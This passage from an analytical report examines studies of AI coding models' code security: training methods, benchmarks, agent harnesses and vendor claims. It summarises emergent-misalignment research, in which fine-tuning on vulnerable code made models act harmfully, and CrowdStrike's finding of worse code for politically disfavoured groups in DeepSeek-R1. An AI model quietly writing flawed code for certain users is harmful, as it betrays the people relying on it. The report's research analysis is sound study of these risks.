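With SafeCoder, 89% to 93% of the programs written by six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were secure, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction training. The share of ordinary programming problems the models solved at the first attempt fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. But CodeQL both selected the training examples and graded the results, which may have inflated the security gain.

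The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to weaknesses missing from the training examples. On those, Mistral 7B improved from 58% to 67%, StarCoder-1B fell from 61% to 57%, and the other two models tested hardly changed. SafeCoder seems to have trained the models to fix particular weaknesses more than to write secure code in general.

GoodVibe, the method from Thang and colleagues, changes much less of the model. It has the model classify code samples as secure or insecure. For each neuron, a small unit of the network, it calculates how strongly the classification error responds to changes in that neuron's parameters. It selects the 50 most influential neurons in each layer and trains only those neurons, using secure answers, with similar neurons sharing the same adjustments. It trains about 1.9 million parameters in models that average 9 billion.

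The table shows the average share of answers judged secure for six open models. Thang and colleagues tried a plain security instruction only in C++ and Java.

| Language | Original models | Original models with a security instruction | GoodVibe |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 35.1% | 51.6% | 87.5% |
| Java | 59.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Go | 40.1% | not tested | 54.0% |
| Swift | 27.3% | not tested | 53.6% |

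In Java, the instruction worked about as well as the training, though a user has to remember to include it. General ability dropped slightly, by an average of about 1% across four benchmarks, one of them in coding. But Thang and colleagues tested function and security on different tasks, so we can't tell how many of the secure programs worked. They used a small language model to assess security, without running the code. The requests came from CyberNative, so part of the improvement may again come from overriding requests for unsafe code.

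*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant to OpenAI's lead, because the models in it could already reason before the training. The researchers selected 1,327 ordinary programming problems where a vulnerability could arise. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve each one with instructions to list the likely weaknesses, draft the code and check it. They then trained four other open models on the problems and R1's reasoning and answers, leaving out the instructions.

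Additional training raised the share of answers from Alibaba's QwQ 32B that were both working and secure from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval, with no security instruction in the prompt. Training it only on injection weaknesses also raised the share on memory-safety tasks by about nine points, so what it learned transferred to a different kind of weakness. QwQ already reasoned before answering, and the training changed what it reasoned about. Training a model of that size cost less than $100, so expense is unlikely to stop a large developer from doing something similar.

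*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from SafeCoder and two other methods weaken when requests are reworded. Only 3% to 17% of answers to the reworded requests were both working and secure.

### What developers say about their own models

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports secure code by default as a separate result. Without security hints, the model scored 61.2 on SecCodeBench, against 52.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. The report presents this as "robust inherent security awareness". On CWEval, 56.3% of the model's answers were both working and secure, a higher share than for DeepSeek V3.2 or GLM-4.7 in the team's comparison. The other 43.7% were broken, insecure or both.

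OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes different training goals for GPT-5-Codex. The company used reinforcement learning, or training by rewards, to make the model match human style, follow instructions precisely and keep running tests until they pass. If the tests include no attack, a version of `find_user` that joins strings could meet all three goals.

OpenAI could also set a secure default in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI says the spec covers underspecified instructions, especially when an agent has to fill in details itself. One such detail is whether to use a parameterised query when the user hasn't mentioned one.

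Making a coding agent safe to run doesn't make the code it writes secure, though the two are easily confused. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI describes running the cloud version in an isolated container with network access off by default. This protects other systems while the agent works, but it doesn't remove an SQL injection flaw from the program the agent delivers.

Anthropic says it puts its secure-coding guidelines into files that its coding agents read, "so the code follows these best practices the minute it's generated". Its engineers therefore don't rely on the model's default alone, although any company would also have house rules that a model couldn't guess. The security company Vidoc Security reports that leaked source code for Claude Code contains an instruction to avoid vulnerabilities such as command injection. If so, the instruction may partly explain why Claude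 Opus 4.6 scored higher inside Claude Code than on its own in Flood's test.

Both companies also offer separate tools for finding flaws in existing code, Anthropic's Claude Security and OpenAI's Codex Security. OpenAI lists several vulnerabilities that its tool found in GnuTLS, a widely used encryption library. These tools can catch insecure code after a model has written it, but only if someone uses them.

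### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The best-known candidate for a model-specific failure comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 and other models 50 coding tasks and varied one sentence of background. The plain version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Others added phrases irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model attempted every task five times with each of the 121 versions of the sentence, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

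CrowdStrike reports that 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable when the prompt had no added phrase. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities, a relative increase of 43%. The code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

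The evidence for less secure code is weaker than the evidence for refusals. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable answers against about 48 without the phrase. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time in a single comparison, assuming the plain version also had 250 answers. With 120 other versions to compare, we would expect a few such gaps even if the phrases had no effect. A consistent rise across many phrases that mention Tibet would be more convincing, but CrowdStrike gives no combined rate for them.

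A language model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 91% of 85 samples, which is good enough to detect a large effect. But an 8-point rise could come partly from the grader if it judged code more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet. Press coverage of an earlier version of the research reported a larger effect. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to nearly twice as many flaws for certain groups.

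CrowdStrike suggests that the behaviour is a side effect of political training, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage particular users. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have linked words like "Uyghurs" to negative behaviour in general, including careless code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause. A more ordinary possibility is that unusual, irrelevant details make any model's code worse.

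R1's developers made a smaller version by training an existing 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that this version often showed even stronger biases than R1. If the original Llama model doesn't have these biases, they must have come from R1's answers.

Even if the effect is real, it explains only part of the insecure code. About 70% of the vulnerable answers in the Tibet case (19 out of 27.2) would be expected without the phrase. If the political bias were removed, R1 would still write insecure code at its ordinary rate.

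### Models trained on insecure code

CrowdStrike's explanation draws on experiments by Betley and others, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. The researchers took post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and trained them further on answers containing security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code. They also behaved harmfully on unrelated requests, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

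A late stage of training can make a model's code less secure without any change to its pretraining. SafeCoder showed that the same stage can also make code more secure. A developer could therefore produce a model-specific failure by post-training a model on a bad set of examples. Betley and others chose vulnerable answers on purpose, so the experiments don't show that commercial models acquired their usual flaws this way.

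### How to tell the two kinds of failure apart

A high vulnerability rate alone doesn't show that a failure is systemic. *I Let Claude Write 80 Functions. 65-75% Had Security Vulnerabilities* tested four Claude models with 20 prompts each. The models had similar vulnerability rates, and Peretz concluded that insecure code is a property of AI code generation rather than a flaw in a specific model. But Anthropic trained all four models, so a fault in its training could produce the same result. With 20 functions per model, the test could also easily have missed a 20-point difference between models.

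A sound diagnosis compares the same tasks across model families, then across versions, and then with one training or prompt factor changed.

| What to vary | Suggests a shared cause | Suggests a cause in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Independently built models fail the same tasks | One family fails where the others succeed |
| Version | The flaw persists in several families | The flaw appears or disappears with one release |
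| One training or prompt factor | The change has a similar effect in every family | The change matters in only one model |

The tasks have to leave the security choice to the model. In Shaw's test, all 12 configurations had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as human-written files of similar size, which Shaw takes as evidence against switching models as a remedy. But 52 of the 100 prompts asked for an insecure setting, such as an open port, and models that follow instructions will look alike on those. Without these prompts, the range widened to 2.4–3.9 times the human rate.

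The results should also be separated by weakness. In the first two comparisons, log injection is consistent with a shared cause, because nearly every model family fails the test and newer versions do no better. OpenAI's lead in October 2025 is consistent with a cause specific to one developer's models, because it appeared with GPT-5 and no competitor matched it at the time. No one has isolated the factor in the commercial models' training that is responsible for either result.

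For DeepSeek-R1, the next step would be to run the same prompts on DeepSeek's earlier and later models and on other families, then compare how much the political phrase changes each one's rate:

```
effect specific to R1 = (rate with phrase − rate without) in R1
                      − (rate with phrase − rate without) in other families
```

R1's rate rose by 8.2 points in the Tibet case. If the same phrase raised the rate in other families from 15% to 21%, only 2.2 of those points would be specific to R1, whereas all 8.2 would be if the other families' rates didn't change. The test would need more answers than CrowdStrike collected for each phrase. Even an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% in one model requires about 410 independent answers with the phrase and 410 without it. The test would also have to compare only the tasks that every model agreed to do, because R1's refusals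 could otherwise change the mix of tasks behind its rate.

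## Do coding agents and whole applications show the same default?

Coding agents write insecure code by default too. When they add features to real projects, more than half of their working code contains the vulnerability that the test checks for. Whole applications have somewhat different flaws from single functions, though. Agents building small new applications rarely leave them open to SQL injection, but often omit usage limits and permission checks.

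### What an agent adds

A model on its own answers once, using only the prompt. In a coding agent, the model runs inside a harness, which is software such as Cursor, Claude Code or Codex that gives the model instructions and tools. Jha and colleagues describe a process in which the harness collects relevant files from the project, the model plans and edits, and the system builds and tests the result. The model then receives any error messages and tries again.

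Access to a project's code and tools could help an agent write safer code. An agent that adds `find_user` to an existing project can see that the other queries use placeholders and do the same. If the project's tests include a user named O'Reilly, the apostrophe breaks a query built by joining strings, which gives the agent a reason to replace it. An agent can also run a security scanner or review its own work.

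*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a case where context helped. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, had to rebuild the error log page of Home Assistant, a home automation program. The original code served the log as a static file, so anyone on the network could read it. The model read the project's file-serving code, found that static files skip the login check, and wrote a page that requires a login. A prompt containing only the missing function would not have shown that static files skip the check.

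The same process can also remove a protection. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna describes how Claude Fable 5 rebuilt a file store in LangChain, a library for AI applications. Its first draft checked that every path, including the prefix used to list files, stayed inside the permitted folder. Claude Code rejected the edit because the model had not yet read the file, and the second draft left out the check on the prefix. The omission may have been harmless, since a prefix outside the folder matched nothing, but functional tests would probably miss a more serious one too.

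Agents also write more code at a time, and some protections have to appear in many places. Suppose every page of an application must check that the visitor owns the record, and an agent omits this check 2% of the time. The chance that at least one page lacks the check is about 10% with five pages and about 98% with 200. Other flaws, such as a default secret key, are in the application's settings, which a test of one function doesn't cover.

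### Complete back ends

*BaxBench*, which Vero and others introduced in 2025, tests whole programs but not agents. The model has to write a complete web back end, the part of an application that runs on a server and answers requests. The 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 web frameworks (libraries that supply the standard parts of a web application) in six programming languages. The testers then attack the programs that pass functional tests.

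On average, around half of the working programs were insecure. When Xu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B write back ends without a security instruction, a similar 49% of its working programs were vulnerable. A back end can have mistakes in several places, and one successful attack is enough to count the whole program as insecure, so these rates don't mean that half of its functions are unsafe.

### Features in existing projects

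Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, which tests agents inside real Python projects. They built each of its 186 tasks in four steps:

1. Find a change that fixed a known vulnerability in an open-source project.
2. Go back to the version before the fix and delete the feature that contained the flaw.
3. Have an agent write a request for that feature without mentioning security.
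4. Check the project's functional and security tests against both the vulnerable and the repaired version.

The projects average 236,000 lines. The reference solutions average 175 lines, compared with about ten for a CWEval task. Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. The table shows how many of the working solutions from each combination were also secure.

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Claude Code |
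|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 of 106 | 22 of 99 | 11 of 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 10 of 40 | 17 of 67 | 16 of 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 of 34 | 15 of 37 | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 of 69 | 20 of 94 | 12 of 65 |

Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent solved 57% of the tasks, the most of any combination, but only about a fifth of its solutions were secure. Across the 12 combinations of model and agent, between 59% and 86% of working solutions were vulnerable. These tasks, like those of Wu and colleagues, come from past human mistakes, so vulnerability rates in everyday work are probably lower.

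One failure shows how much a secure solution can depend on the rest of a project. In Django, a Python web framework, the agent had to write the function that checks a password. The secure version does the same slow calculation even when an account has no usable password, but the agent's version returned immediately in that case. An attacker could measure the difference in response time and work out which usernames exist. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because the agent's function always returns the correct answer.

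### What security reminders did for agents

The agents in these tests already had a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger approaches with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. In one, the agent chose the likely weaknesses from a list before it started. In the other, the researchers told it which type of weakness to avoid.

| Guidance | Worked | Worked and secure |
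|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent identifies the risks | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the risk | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the risk increased the number of secure solutions by six across 186 tasks. This closed about 11% of the gap between working and secure code, by the formula used earlier for bare models. In the CWEval experiment by Xu and colleagues, describing the likely risks closed about 70% of the gap, although that experiment compared it with no reminder at all. When the agent identified the risks itself, the gap narrowed more, but mainly because fewer solutions worked.

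The agent often failed to identify the right risk. It chose an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, but included only 67% of the relevant types for its secure solutions and 56% for solutions that worked but were insecure. So in many cases the agent listed the right weakness type and still wrote the flaw. In a large project, an agent can know that path traversal is a risk without knowing which of several functions needs the check. Zhao and colleagues tested only one model this way, and newer models may make better use of a warning.

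### New applications

The security startup Tenzai compared five agents in December 2025: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin. According to SecurityWeek, each built the same three applications from identical prompts, and Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities across the 15 applications. A blog post, *Tenzai's Head-to-Head Test of Five Vibe-Coders Crowned One Clear Winner*, lists 16 vulnerabilities for Claude Code, 14 for Devin and 13 for each of the others. Chance could easily explain differences that small. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, report that Tenzai had hoped to identify the best agent for security but found no winner.

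The testers reported in their summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026) that none of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. The agents consistently used parameterised queries. They often didn't clean visitors' text, but their proper use of front-end frameworks kept it from running as code. A test of a single function could count the same omission as a vulnerability, so such tests may overstate the risk of cross-site scripting in complete applications. With only 15 applications, though, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18% for either flaw.

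The agents did worse on rules specific to an application. Digital Today reports that every agent except Codex let a shopper order a negative quantity, which reverses the transaction. No standard library call prevents this, because whether a negative number is valid depends on what it represents.

Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, published in July 2026, covers 28 codebases. Twenty-seven are small applications, either URL shorteners that Anthropic's models built from a careful specification or message boards that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models built from a request along the lines of "make me a simple board". The other is a mature message board that AI had restructured to make it more secure. Xint, which sells automated security testing, reported 434 flaws.

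| Type of flaw | 27 small applications | Hardened large application |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion, including missing rate limits | 71 | 22 |
| Faulty permission checks | 22 | 66 |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 3 | 41 |
| Weak credentials and exposed secrets | 18 | 0 |
| Other | 82 | 109 |
| Total | 196 | 238 |

Xint's conclusion that injection "barely showed up" is true only of the small applications. In the large one, injection accounted for 17% of the findings. Some of those flaws may have been in the original code, so they don't necessarily show what an agent writes from scratch.

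Exposed secrets were the most serious problem in the small applications, accounting for 11 of the 23 critical findings. A typical case is a default key that the application uses to sign login sessions. Anyone who knows the default can forge a session and log in as someone else. The application works normally with the default key, so the agent gets no error prompting it to replace the key.

Permission flaws rose from 11% of findings in the small applications to 28% in the large one, which Xint takes as evidence that agents lose track of permissions as an application grows. That may be right, but a larger application also has more places to miss a check, so an agent with a constant error rate would still leave more gaps. Xint is also inconsistent about how it confirmed the flaws, saying in one place that it proved all 434 exploitable and in another that it did not run live exploits.

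The study also can't show how much a good specification helps. The detailed specification was for a URL shortener, and the casual request was for a message board, which has different risks. OpenAI's models built only the message board. A fair test would have the same models build the same application from both kinds of request.

### Fifteen vulnerabilities per codebase

Secure Code Warrior (2026), a company that sells secure-coding training, ran a much larger test in July. Sixteen models each built an application ten times in each of 11 frameworks, producing 1,760 codebases. On average, a codebase had 15 confirmed vulnerabilities, 4.3 of them severe. RMIT University in Australia helped develop the method and co-authored the original study of six models, but the company extended it to 16 models on its own.

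For its *AI Trust Index*, Secure Code Warrior scanned every codebase with three static analysers, then used an AI agent to check the findings for false alarms, but not for missed flaws. *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reports that the most common weakness was writing sensitive information to log files. Injection was also among the most common groups of weaknesses, in contrast to Tenzai's result. Secure Code Warrior scanned source code while Tenzai looked for exploitable flaws, so the scanners may have counted some code that a framework makes harmless.

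Ong and Vikati ran two of the same scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on the applications from their 12 sessions with Claude Code and Codex. The scanners found nothing, although attacks on those applications succeeded. For example, two of Claude's three Next.js applications accepted an uploaded `.exe` file even though the request allowed only CSV and JSON. An agent that used these scanners to check its own work would have missed such flaws. The difference between a count of 15 in one test and zero in another also suggests that the number depends heavily on the applications and scanning rules.

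In other tests, most of the work examined had at least one flaw. TechIntelPro (2026) reports that DryRun Security, which sells code-review tools, had Claude, Codex and Gemini build two applications through a series of proposed changes. Of the 30 changes, 26 introduced a vulnerability. Jha and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 AI-built applications. These figures show that flaws are common, but not whether agents write safer functions than bare models, because a single mistake is enough for a large application to count as vulnerable.

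### Vulnerabilities in published software

Some of these flaws reach software that people use. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists published vulnerabilities that researchers have traced to AI-written code. It had 78 entries for 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. One, linked to Claude Code, let an outsider gain administrator access to the application MyTube by registering a passkey.

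The researchers found those 78 cases by scanning 46,831 security advisories, but the resulting 0.17% understates AI's share of the vulnerabilities. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories. They also need evidence that an AI tool wrote the code, and developers can remove that evidence. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Georgia Tech's Hanqing Zhao calls an earlier count of 74 a lower bound and says it shouldn't be read as a ratio. He cites OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 advisories, of which the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

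Calculating a vulnerability rate would also require knowing how much AI-written code is in use and how thoroughly people have searched it for flaws. Without that, the count can't be used to rank vendors. Suppose two tools each cause 100 published vulnerabilities, but one leaves its name on 90% of its changes and the other on 10%. The radar would find at most 90 cases for the first tool and 10 for the second. A popular tool would also have more cases than a rarely used one, even if its code were safer.

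Growth in the count is also hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Agents may have written worse code, people may have used them more, or people may have reported more of the flaws in their code.

### Model, harness or specification

Endor Labs has run many combinations of models and harnesses for its ranking based on SusVibes. It sells a security add-on for coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that agents need one, but no obvious interest in which model does best. The figures below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and, for Fable 5, from Compagna.

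| Model | Worked and secure in Cursor | Worked and secure in the developer's own harness | Vulnerable share of working code in Cursor | Same share in the developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.6% | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.4% | 16.8% | 77% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7% | 14.5% | 73% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.0% | 19.0% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 22.4% | 72% | 64% |

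All five models produced secure solutions more often in Cursor, by an average of four points. For GPT-5.5, this was because more of the model's code worked in Cursor, even though a larger share of that working code was vulnerable than in OpenAI's Codex.

Fable 5's results differed most between harnesses. Among the tasks where both harnesses produced working code, only Cursor's code was secure on 13 and only Claude Code's was secure on three. If the harnesses were equally likely to produce secure code, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Cursor served a mix of Fable 5 variants with and without reasoning, which may account for some of the difference, but the harness probably mattered too. In Wagtail, a system for managing websites, the agent in Cursor searched the project for an escaping function and used it, while the agent in Claude Code looked at the same files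 but left the text unescaped.

Newer models made a larger difference. In Claude Code, the share of tasks solved securely rose from 6.1% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 37.4% with Fable 5.1, though Claude Code also changed during that period, so the model may not account for the whole rise. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the share in Codex was 20.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.1% with GPT-6 Astra. Among the five models that Endor Labs tested in Cursor in April and May 2026, the share ranged from 14% to 24%. For someone choosing between current products, the harness can therefore matter as much as the model.

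Endor Labs doesn't count solutions that repeat a published fix the model memorized in training. If it did, Claude Opus 5 would score 46.4% and overtake Fable 5.1, at 41.3%. Excluding these solutions gives a better idea of how an agent will do on private code, which it hasn't seen. But it may slightly understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks even if it hadn't memorized the fix.

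Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of the harness by comparing only tasks that every model or harness being compared had solved. The share of solutions that were secure ranged from 18% to 30% across models and from 17% to 23% across harnesses. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any harness, so the 12-point difference between models could come from four or five tasks in each harness.

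The web framework can matter more than either. In Ong and Vikati's test, both agents scored roughly 20 points lower with Next.js than with FastAPI. About half of that drop came from six tests where FastAPI supplies the protection automatically. Even with identical requests, Claude's three Next.js runs ranged from 60% to 92%. Secure Code Warrior also found that a model ranked fifth overall came last in one framework.

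The effect of the specification seems to depend on the task. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that in a study of 10,517 AI-built applications, asking for "production-ready" code reduced vulnerabilities by 27 percentage points. In Andročec's smaller test, a list of security requirements roughly halved the number of flaws. A user can briefly tell an agent to add rate limits or hash passwords, but a short instruction is much less likely to prevent the timing leak in Django, because the user would have to know about the leak to mention it.
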